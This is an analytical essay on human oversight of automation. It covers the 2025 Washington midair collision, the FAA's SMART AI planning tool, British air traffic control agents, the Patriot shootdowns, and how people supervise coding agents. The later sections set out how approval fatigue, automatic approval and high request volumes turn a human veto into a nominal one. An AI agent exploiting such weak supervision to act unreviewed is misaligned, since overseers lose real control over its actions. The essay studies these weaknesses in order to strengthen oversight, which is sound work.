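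The tower had also come to depend on pilots' assurances. A former manager said the tower used pilots' visual separation "99% of the time" to keep helicopters and airliners apart. An Army instructor admitted he had sometimes reported traffic in sight before he could see it, because he knew the traffic was far away and he might otherwise have to wait. In November 2024, FAA auditors also heard a controller tell arriving airliners that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopters had said so.

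Each shortcut saved time and usually did no harm, so people on both sides had little reason to stop. As a result, "traffic in sight" no longer reliably meant that a pilot had seen the traffic. The controller was therefore using an unreliable report to check a conflict alert that was itself prone to false alarms.

### The metering tool that nobody turned on

The jet was originally going to land on runway 1, which would have kept it off the path that crossed the helicopter route. The controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33 because arrivals were too close together for waiting aircraft to take off between them.

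The tower had asked the Potomac approach facility, which sends it arriving aircraft, to keep them at least 4 miles apart. Nine of the 16 aircraft that arrived between 8:15 p.m. and the collision had smaller gaps. Controllers routinely made room by sending some arrivals to runway 33. The crew ahead of Flight 5342 declined to switch. Flight 5342's captain told his first officer, "I really don't want to", but then agreed.

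Potomac already had software, called time-based flow management, that could have helped. It schedules arrivals much as NASA's Traffic Management Advisor does, spreading traffic out before it gets to the airport. The FAA had installed it 10 to 12 years earlier and trained the controllers but had never activated it, citing budget constraints and other priorities.

In 2023, Potomac also asked to reduce the maximum arrival rate on runway 1 in good weather from 36 an hour to 32. The tower's operations manager said district management called the request "too political". Controllers had to manage the excess traffic themselves, which they described as making it work.

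Better spacing might have kept Flight 5342 on runway 1, but that doesn't mean leaving the tool unused caused the accident, because controllers had other ways to create gaps and airliners would sometimes have used runway 33 anyway. The stronger argument is that metering would have reduced the controller's workload every evening, including the night of the accident, hours or minutes before anyone needed to judge an alert.

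### Warnings the FAA already had

The FAA also had evidence that the helicopter route was dangerous. Its radar data recorded encounters between helicopters on the routes and airliners using the airport, in enough detail to map where they occurred most often. Most of the problem didn't appear in voluntary reports, which described only 33 close calls between airliners and helicopters from 1988 to 2024, or about one a year.

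People had also noticed the danger. In June 2022, an outside inspection of the tower found 33 violations of required practice by the second afternoon, and the inspectors stopped to help the tower fix them. One inspector later told the tower's manager he was concerned about conflicts with the helicopter routes. In 2023, inspectors saw helicopters fly close to arriving airliners, and even beneath their approach path, without the controller telling either crew. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had failed to recognise such findings as signs of a wider problem and to act on repeated concerns about a collision.

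An override by the controller, who had 26 seconds to act, could have saved two aircraft. Moving the route would have protected those two and every later flight, and managers had years to do it.

### What the NTSB blamed

In its probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review the route and the available data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The air traffic system also relied too much on visual separation to keep traffic moving.

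The NTSB named three other causes:

- The helicopter's crew did not apply visual separation effectively.
- The tower team lost track of the situation under the workload of the combined positions, and had no process for assessing risks as they arose.
- The Army had not made sure its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters, so the helicopter was flying above the route's maximum altitude.

The contributing factors include the limits of the warning systems on both aircraft and the airport's unsustainable arrival rate. The tower's conflict alert is not among the causes or the contributing factors. A clearer alert might have led to a better response, but almost everything that made the collision likely would already have happened by then.

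### Graded alerts and the FAA's response

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In one, it asked the FAA to make conflict alerts reflect the severity of the conflict and to train controllers on the new version. An FAA manager testified that, with available improvements, the software could use different colours or sounds for the three algorithms. Allendoerfer and colleagues had proposed graded alerts in 2007.

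With a different sound for each algorithm, controllers would know why an alert had gone off, but not necessarily how urgent it was. Two aircraft that are close together but moving apart are in less danger than two that are farther apart but on course to collide. The NTSB expects graded alerts to improve reaction times, but in this accident they might have helped more by making the controller doubt the instructor's answer and give an order instead of asking a question.

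The FAA acted quickly on the helicopter route. In March 2025 it removed the section near the airport and restricted the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. It had already cut the maximum arrival rate to 30 an hour. Potomac began limited use of the metering tool in October 2025, and the FAA expected full use by March 2026.

The FAA has been slower to require new cockpit equipment. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*, reported that in September 2026 the NTSB rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses, including its failure to commit to requiring ADS-B In. The FAA's head had said in July the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from it. The House had passed a broad aviation safety bill 396 to 10 in April, while a rival Senate bill had fallen one vote short in the House. Shepardson doesn't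 list all 11 rejected responses, so the one on graded alerts may or may not be among them.

By September the FAA had also reviewed helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing those in six more, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. In November, a National Academies report warned of continuing risks at the Washington airport and called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic the airport can handle (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

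## AI in air traffic control, 2020 to 2026

The FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI tool for planning traffic, at Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026, less than 20 months after the collision over the Potomac. Seven weeks later it extended SMART to all 22 US en route centres. The tool recommends changes to schedules and routes but gives no instructions to aircraft. British researchers have built AI agents that issue clearances, but only to simulated aircraft.

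### What SMART predicts and who gets its advice

The FAA hired Air Space Intelligence in June 2026 to build two linked products, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). One is a new data system for the command centre that manages traffic flow across the country. It estimates how much traffic is coming and how much the airports and airspace can handle. The other, SMART, uses the system's data to find congestion before aircraft depart, in some cases months ahead, and to suggest better routes and times. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (2026) puts the contract at $875 million over 12 years. The company had already made software for dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers, but NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) describes SMART as a significantly bigger test.

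SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, describes how a recommendation reaches a control room:

1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and forward scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The command centre sends them to individual control facilities.
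3. Managers at each facility decide whether to carry them out.

The controllers who will handle the traffic have no step of their own in this process, but they remain responsible for separating the aircraft that reach them under the accepted recommendations. URET let controllers test an idea before acting on it, but if a SMART recommendation overloads a sector, the controller there may find out only when the aircraft arrive, unless the older alert for excess traffic warns them first.

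Having several reviewers helps only if each of them checks. Suppose a bad recommendation has to get past three people, and each would miss it 20% of the time. If they check independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If the second and third don't check because they assume the first has, it will get through 20% of the time. Local managers are probably the most valuable reviewers because they know things that may not be in the data, such as how a particular sector operates when storms close its usual routes.

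By 10 November, the FAA said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time. The figures cover only changes that people accepted, so they can't show how good SMART's advice is overall or how often managers rejected it. They also exclude any extra work for the sectors that received the rerouted flights.

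It is unclear which job the FAA was evaluating. Before the launch, AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reported that SMART would start with en route traffic at 24,000 feet and above. In October, Shepardson reported that its first task would be to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather. The FAA's November results were about rerouting, so they would reveal little about how well SMART reschedules cancelled flights.

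### The argument over the rollout

More than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA in October to pause SMART. They said they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no effort to train staff to use it. Johnsson (2026) reported in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* that Democrats also wanted Congress's audit office to review how the FAA had assessed the risks. The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation around Washington but expanded SMART nationwide on day 50. In its announcement, the FAA didn't address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

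Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, asking which data the FAA had used to validate SMART and what would happen if it failed. They also raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool* reported that the lawmakers called SMART "largely untested" in the letter, and that the FAA declined to comment publicly but said it would answer them directly.

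The government's main reply has been that people remain in charge. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* likewise describes a planning layer that leaves separation to controllers. This is a good answer to the fear that software will steer aircraft into each other, but the lawmakers were mostly asking whether SMART's advice is sound. Washington's controllers had shown in 2025 how poor planning can use up the attention they need for separation.

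Planners already make these decisions using numerous screens and spreadsheets, and they make mistakes too. A bad recommendation about a flight still at the gate is much easier to reverse than a bad clearance. These are reasons for the FAA to try SMART, but not to cut the trial short. The early savings were so small that the FAA would probably have lost little by finishing the evaluation.

The lawmakers also wanted to know whether controllers can reject a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records rejections. Without those records, the FAA can't check whether people are rejecting the right recommendations.

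The controllers' union, NATCA, has not endorsed the rollout. It told NPR that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, and so couldn't comment on how it would affect the workforce. The FAA and Dave Riley, a retired controller interviewed by NPR, gave the assurance that humans would keep separating aircraft. Riley expected SMART to be "another tool in the toolbox" and doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers. Leaving the union out was a strange choice, because earlier tools had gained much from working controllers who tested them and trained their colleagues.

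Three days after SMART's nationwide launch, a telecommunications failure led to a nearly five-hour ground stop across the country. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because it doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That separation is a safeguard, since managers can go back to their previous methods if SMART stops working. The safeguard will weaken if airlines schedule more flights because of SMART, or if managers get out of practice at planning without it.

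### Putting AI agents through a trainee's exams

The British agents come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs most of Britain's en route control. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) that academic research has made little practical progress because it simplifies the job too much. They therefore tested agents on exercises that NATS uses to train people.

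New NATS trainees take a five-month basic course, which includes about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication and human factors. Carvell and colleagues worked with controllers and instructors for a year to adapt the course for AI agents, and kept all the subjects except communication and human factors. The agents are not tested on radio use because they send clearances through software.

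The agents' developers could practise on the training exercises as often as they liked, but they could not see the final exams. Each exam had three half-hour runs. An instructor watched each run, graded the agent in every subject on a four-point scale and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then used the reports to decide whether the agent was satisfactory in each subject. As with human trainees, failing one subject meant failing the exam.

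Neither agent uses a neural network. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules, which its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon generates a path for every aircraft and keeps adjusting the paths to make them safer and shorter.

| Agent and exam date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Passed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
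| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessor's comments recorded no losses of separation. NATS teaches controllers to *ensure* separation, which means giving clearances that stay safe even if the controller never speaks to the aircraft again. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through another's altitude. A controller can clear it to 1,000 feet below the other and wait until they have passed. An agent that clears it all the way up because it predicts that the two will miss each other is relying on the wind, the pilots' reactions and a working radio, even if the prediction turns out to be right. The assessor found that Hawk gave one unsafe clearance and failed to ensure separation in six cases.

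The strict standard also makes sense statistically. Zero losses of separation in 90 minutes of simulation only rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about two an hour, which would be dangerously high. Instructors who examine how an agent keeps aircraft apart can learn far more from a short test than an automated count of failures would show.

Instructors who act as judges may prefer what they teach. Falcon scored lower than Hawk on controlling partly because it searches for highly optimised paths instead of orderly, repeatable ones. The instructors may have penalised good solutions for looking unfamiliar, much as the controllers in the MUFASA experiment rejected workable advice. But there is also a practical reason to prefer orderly traffic, because it is easier for a person to understand and take over.

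To check that instructors agree with each other, the researchers had at least seven of them grade the same 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59. A second measure, Kendall's *W*, was 0.64, but this adds little because the two are closely related. With *m* judges and an average correlation *r*, and ignoring ties,

*W* = (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) / *m*

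which gives 0.65 for seven judges. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, though "moderate" seems closer for a correlation of 0.59. More usefully, instructors were about as consistent when they graded agents as when they graded trainees.

Hawk made real progress in seven months, but the developers had the assessor's comments on the first exam, and the second appears to have used the same three exercises, so some of the changes may have helped with those exercises more than with control in general. The basic course is only the start of a controller's training. The test used preset agreements with neighbouring sectors, and wind could be switched off if an agent couldn't handle it.

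The "human in the loop" in the paper's title is an examiner. Nobody had to notice a bad clearance and stop it before it reached an aircraft, so the results can't show whether a controller could supervise Hawk. An agent with a few subtle safety faults might be harder to supervise than one that makes obvious mistakes.

### An agent that rehearses its plans

One possible remedy for the safety failures is to make the agent test what would happen if nobody could send further instructions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent called Mallard that does this. Mallard runs on the same simulator as Hawk and Falcon but works in more orderly airspace, where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane on each side.

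The outer lanes are 7 nautical miles apart. Aircraft should stay within 1 mile of their lane, so two aircraft in different outer lanes should be at least 5 miles apart, the usual en route minimum. The agent can therefore choose from a few lanes and altitudes instead of considering every possible heading.

Mallard repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It gives each aircraft the most efficient plan, ignoring other traffic.
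2. It simulates the next hour with everyone following those plans. It repeats the simulation with different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact.
3. It takes the earliest conflict, identifies its type and tries solutions from a ranked list. For a head-on conflict, it might move both aircraft into parallel lanes.
4. It simulates the whole sector again to see whether the solution has caused a new conflict. If so, it tries to solve that one too, up to three conflicts deep, and then backtracks.
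5. It accepts the first complete plan that is safe in every simulation. If it finds none, it falls back on cautious vertical separation.

Each planned clearance has three parts: the condition that triggers it, the instruction, and a condition showing that the aircraft has complied. For example, Mallard might clear an aircraft to rejoin its route once it is more than 5 miles to the side of another, instead of at a fixed time. If the wind delays the aircraft, the clearance comes later.

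This structure makes Mallard's decisions unusually easy to inspect, because a controller can trace an instruction to its trigger, its manoeuvre and the conflict the manoeuvre was meant to solve. The agent also can't reverse a turn or a climb while the conflict that caused it remains, which should prevent the constant changes of advice that made VERA's suggestions useless at Maastricht.

But the trace shows only that Mallard followed its method. If the simulator has the wrong performance data for an aircraft, every step can be correct and the clearance can still be dangerous. A controller would need separate evidence, such as the aircraft's actual rate of climb, to catch this. And because Mallard accepts the first safe plan it finds, the reason it didn't choose another solution may be that the other one was lower on the list.

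Inspection also takes time. If a sector handles 40 flights an hour and each needs five clearances, a controller who spends 10 seconds checking each clearance will spend about 33 minutes of every hour on checks. Controllers would probably have to check only unusual clearances, and someone would have to decide which ones count as unusual.

Kent and colleagues have so far reported walkthroughs with British controllers and tests in simplified scenarios, where Mallard resolved the conflicts and its behaviour matched expert reasoning. Carvell and colleagues plan to put Mallard through the trainee exam when it is ready. The exam would be a good test of whether simulating a radio failure is enough to satisfy an instructor that separation is ensured.

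### Europe's three roles for the controller

Europe's automation roadmap describes how the controller's job changes gradually as automation increases. At lower levels, the controller is the decision-maker, and software supplies information and options. The controller then becomes a director, who assigns tasks to the software and oversees them. At higher levels, the controller is a supervisor, who steps in when the automation can't handle a situation.

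Europe hasn't got far beyond the first role. Carvell and colleagues think ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype, has come the closest of any system to automating controllers' decisions. It isn't yet in operation and uses hand-written methods instead of modern AI.

One way to introduce more automation is to divide the traffic by flight, so that the machine handles simple flights and the controller handles the rest. This sounds like a clean division, but conflicts involve pairs of aircraft. With 20 aircraft in a sector there are 190 pairs. If the machine handles 15 aircraft and the controller handles five, the pairs divide as follows:

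- 105 pairs in which the machine controls both aircraft
- 10 pairs in which the controller controls both
- 75 pairs in which each controls one

The controller handles five of the 20 aircraft, but 45% of all possible pairs include at least one of those five. To keep them safe, the controller has to know the machine's planned moves for the other 15. The controller and the machine also need a rule for which of them moves its aircraft in a mixed pair. Without one, each may wait for the other, or both may turn their aircraft the same way.

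Override could then mean several things. A controller might reject one instruction and leave the flight with the machine, which would have to plan again without repeating the mistake. Or the controller might take over the whole flight, as AERA's designers intended, and become responsible for separating it from everything else. Keeping flights separated gets harder with each one the controller takes. Taking back all 20 may be impossible if the sector accepted that many only because the machine was handling most of them.

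A controller could keep an effective veto over any single flight but have none over the system as a whole. Keeping a veto over the whole system would mean accepting less traffic and giving up some of the capacity that automation was supposed to provide.

### What Europe's regulator means by override

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning classifies AI into three levels, each with two parts, based on how the AI shares work and authority with people.

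| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Provides information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks that the person has assigned | Full: the person can check every decision and intervene in every action |
| 2B, collaboration | Works with the person towards a shared goal, and the two can reassign tasks as they go | Partial: the person supervises and can intervene in every action |
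| 3A | Decides and acts, with safeguards | Limited: the person can override when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None |

EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming" only for level 2. SMART would probably count as 1B. A European director's tools would be close to 2A, and a supervisor's tools could be 2B or 3A, depending on how closely the supervisor watches them.

The change from 2B to 3A matters most for oversight. At 2B the person can notice a problem independently and intervene, but at 3A the person mainly waits for an alert, so the override works only if something detects the fault and sends one. An agent that has misjudged an aircraft's climb may not detect its own error. A separate monitor with its own data would help, for the same reason that ICAO wanted collision avoidance to be independent of the equipment used for separation.

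This guidance isn't binding. In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on a first formal proposal for making AI trustworthy, covering levels 1 and 2. It planned a second proposal to apply the requirements to particular fields of aviation. The work so far focuses on machine learning, so rule-based agents like Hawk and Mallard may fall outside it, even though they would have much more authority than many machine-learning systems. Regulators would do better to base override requirements on what a system can do without permission.

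### Who has the final say if nobody acts

Officials use the term "final authority" for arrangements that leave people with very different amounts of control. The entries below for the two European roles are an interpretation of the roadmap, because the details would depend on the tool.

| System | What the person sees | Time to refuse | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | A recommended change to a schedule or route | Usually long enough to discuss it | The existing plan stands |
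| Hawk and Falcon | Simulated traffic and the agent's clearances | None, because instructors only grade | The clearance takes effect |
| Mallard | Planned clearances, with their triggers and reasons | From almost none to many minutes | The clearance goes out when its trigger is met |
| Europe's director | The progress of tasks handed to the machine | Until the machine completes each step | The machine finishes the task |
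| Europe's supervisor | The overall traffic, and alerts | Whatever remains after noticing a problem | The machine keeps controlling |

SMART passes this test best, at least for managers. They have time to consider a recommendation, and it has no effect unless somebody forwards it. Their authority would weaken if the FAA treated acceptance as normal and asked managers to justify each refusal.

Mallard's planned clearances could give a supervisor useful notice, since a condition such as "when the aircraft have passed" may not be met for ten minutes. But the first step of a lane change can trigger immediately. A control centre could require approval for such steps, or delay them for a few seconds when the traffic allows. For an urgent conflict, even a short delay might be worse than an occasional bad clearance, and the controller would then have to decide beforehand whether to let the agent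 control that traffic.

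## Supervising AI agents in fast operations

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army let its Patriot air defence batteries fire at incoming missiles unless the crew stopped them, because a ballistic missile leaves little time for anyone to approve a launch. Within weeks, Patriots had shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. People who supervise software agents usually have less at stake, but they may have to make hundreds of decisions a day.

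### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew monitors the airspace on screens. In semi-automatic mode, roughly level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, the crew must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, level 6, the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless the crew intervene.

Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that he was told engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, which was built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly aircraft, so it has far more chances to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in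 1991, and the apparent success made the Army complacent. By 2002, Army guidance had made automatic mode the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

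Other sources give the crews much less time. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The British inquiry's figure is probably more accurate for the Tornado, because the inquiry had witness statements from both countries. The ten-second figure may describe other engagements.

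A minute is about twice as long as a pilot gets from a TCAS resolution advisory. The crew also had the power to hold fire. What they lacked was information and the right training:

- The Tornado's identification transponder wasn't answering, probably because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
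- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.
- The crew had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.

US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Ministry of Defence agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the contributing factors.

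The second shootdown followed an attempt to give people more control. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, but a ready launcher in automatic mode fires at once. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

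The standby setting had turned an ordinary order to prepare into an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this was unfair, and the safeguard's design does seem more to blame. A control meant for stopping a machine should do nothing else, and its position should be obvious to the person giving the order.

### Why the crews believed the machine

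The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described conditions that were unusual for the Patriot, a system designed to face heavy missile attacks. In 30 days of fighting, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

Because there were so few real targets, the Patriot system could be very accurate overall and still make mistakes in a large share of its engagements. American Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but those two made up 18% of their 11 engagements. Most conflict alerts are false for the same reason, but a controller can ignore a false alert, whereas a missile strike can't be undone.

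The Army had some warning that the Patriot system misclassified tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had found the problem, but developers didn't fully fix it, and crews' training and procedures didn't cover it. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised their training for emphasising rote drills over judgement. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

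The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to match. This was sensible for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft, but not for every war. Suppose crews with a veto would stop half of all wrong launches and 5% of right ones (both figures are invented). If 2 launches in 11 are wrong, the veto does more good than harm unless letting a missile through is more than about 2.2 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If only one launch in 100 is wrong, as might happen in a mass missile attack, the veto does more harm than good if letting a missile through is more than about a tenth as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Hawley, who is generally pessimistic about automatic mode, accepts it for attacks that would overwhelm human operators.

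After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so Patriot was effectively out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop. The Army later changed the command process and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

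### When the crew overruled a correct machine

The Navy gave its crews more say over Aegis, a similar missile system on its ships. Several sailors took part in identifying a track, and they could do it manually even when the system was in an autonomous mode. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

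Cummings blames the display, which didn't show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out during combat by comparing numbers taken at different times. CSET attributes the Vincennes and Patriot cases to opposite organisational biases, one towards people and the other towards the machine. But in both cases the crew had too little usable information to tell a threat from a friendly or civilian aircraft, and giving more authority to either the people or the machine wouldn't have supplied it.

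### What military policy now requires

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and people may exercise their judgment when they decide how, when and where to use a weapon, instead of when it fires.

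The directive's more specific requirements would have helped in 2003. It requires crews to be trained in what the autonomous functions can and can't do under realistic conditions, and displays to be readily understandable to trained operators. A weapon must stop or request more input if it can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended. The system must also be tested again after any change to how it operates, including changes caused by machine learning.

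An article in War on the Rocks argues that the phrase "in the loop" wrongly implies continuous supervision, which even many conventional weapons don't have, and that the emphasis should be on judgement before deployment. The Tornado case partly supports this, because the Ministry of Defence thought somebody should have narrowed the system's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles to match what Iraq had. But judgement before deployment can also be wrong, and the crew were the last people who could have corrected the mistake.

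Hawley is sceptical of general promises of human control. For about 20 years, American air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. In practice, he says, this could mean little more than having somebody at the console.

Congress may make the rules more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require ways to intervene in or terminate an engagement, enough monitoring data for operators, and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. ARI, an advocacy group, wants at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. That would prevent the most reflexive approvals,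 but the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover autonomous systems in cyberspace, so it doesn't apply to software agents that defend military networks, even though these agents may act faster than any missile crew could follow.

### How people supervise coding agents

The best public data on supervising software agents are about Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. By default, it asks the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models for a report that The Greek Courier republished as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

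Users rarely refuse permission requests from AI agents. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate at 93%. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports 97% for single commands and suggests that users are more willing to reject a plan for a whole task. The two rates may cover different periods or kinds of request.

As with controllers, the approval rate doesn't show whether people approve the right requests, since most requests may have been harmless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

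Behaviour changes with experience, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Use of automatic approval for all actions | About 20%, among people with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Interruptions while the agent is working | 5%, at about 10 sessions | About 9% |

These trends are compatible. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because refusing the next request also stops the agent. With automatic approval on, the user can only watch and interrupt. Experienced users therefore seem to be moving from approval to supervision, or from level 5 to something like level 6.

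Interrupting more often doesn't mean that experienced users supervise well. They may spot more mistakes, but they may also set harder tasks or change their minds more often. The people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, since cautious users could have given up earlier. Anthropic's researchers also point out that some users may be changing the settings to suit their preferences.

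The median turn, in which the agent works without further input, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, which exceeds Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention, and they are probably longer now. Most users presumably do something else during these long turns and then look at the result.

AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. These pauses are useful because the user doesn't have to watch for the moments when the agent finds something unclear. They don't help when the agent is confidently wrong, a weakness of any system that relies on the automation to alert its supervisor.

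People who supervise AI agents get far more practice than pilots do with TCAS advisories. Anthropic found that Claude Code users use it for an average of 20 hours a week. But nearly all of that practice is in accepting sound work. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a user sees 100 a day, they will see a dangerous one about once every two working weeks.

Companies could measure how well people catch agents' faults by planting some in live work, which a control centre can't do safely. For example, a company could show a developer a dangerous command and block it from running even if the developer approves it. If 50 developers each see 100 requests a day, planting one in every 500 would give ten tests a day. The company should tell developers that it does this, and it should use the results to fix the requests before blaming anyone for approving them.

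### Missed warnings in cyber defence

Security analysts have dealt with too many alerts for longer than users of coding agents have. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, asked analysts in security operations centres about the alarms they investigate. The analysts confirmed that very few alarms led to a real attack, but attributed many of the rest to "benign triggers", meaning the software had correctly detected something that had a legitimate explanation. For example, an administrator copying files at midnight can look the same as someone stealing them. Air traffic researchers would call this a nuisance alert, and better detection alone won't remove it, because the software also needs information about what people in the organisation are supposed to be doing.

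Wrongly dismissing a warning can do serious harm. In 2013, criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. A report by the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), described how the company appeared to have missed several automated warnings while the thieves were installing malware. According to press accounts cited in the report, the security product could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's team had turned that function off.

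Target had days to respond, so reaction time wasn't the problem. Letting the product delete suspicious files might have prevented the theft, but it could also have deleted legitimate software from the tills. A middle course would have been to isolate the affected computers until somebody checked them, which would have been quick and fairly easy to undo, though it might have closed some checkouts.

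### One supervisor and twenty agents

Suppose one person supervises 20 agents, each of which asks for approval every 5 minutes, and that reviewing a request takes 30 seconds. With *N* agents, a review time of *s* and an interval of *T* between requests, the share of the supervisor's time that the reviews need is

*N* × *s* / *T* = 20 × 30 / 300 = 2

The agents produce 240 requests an hour, which need 120 minutes of reviewing. What happens next depends on the design.

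If the agents stop and wait, the supervisor can answer 120 requests an hour, so each agent gets an answer every 10 minutes instead of every 5. The agents then spend about half their time idle. This is safe but looks wasteful, and a manager will probably ask the supervisor to go faster. To answer every request on time, the supervisor would have to spend 15 seconds on each with no breaks, or about 10 seconds to be busy only 70% of the time.

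If the agents go ahead unless somebody objects in time, half the actions happen without review. The company could still truthfully say that a person was able to veto each one.

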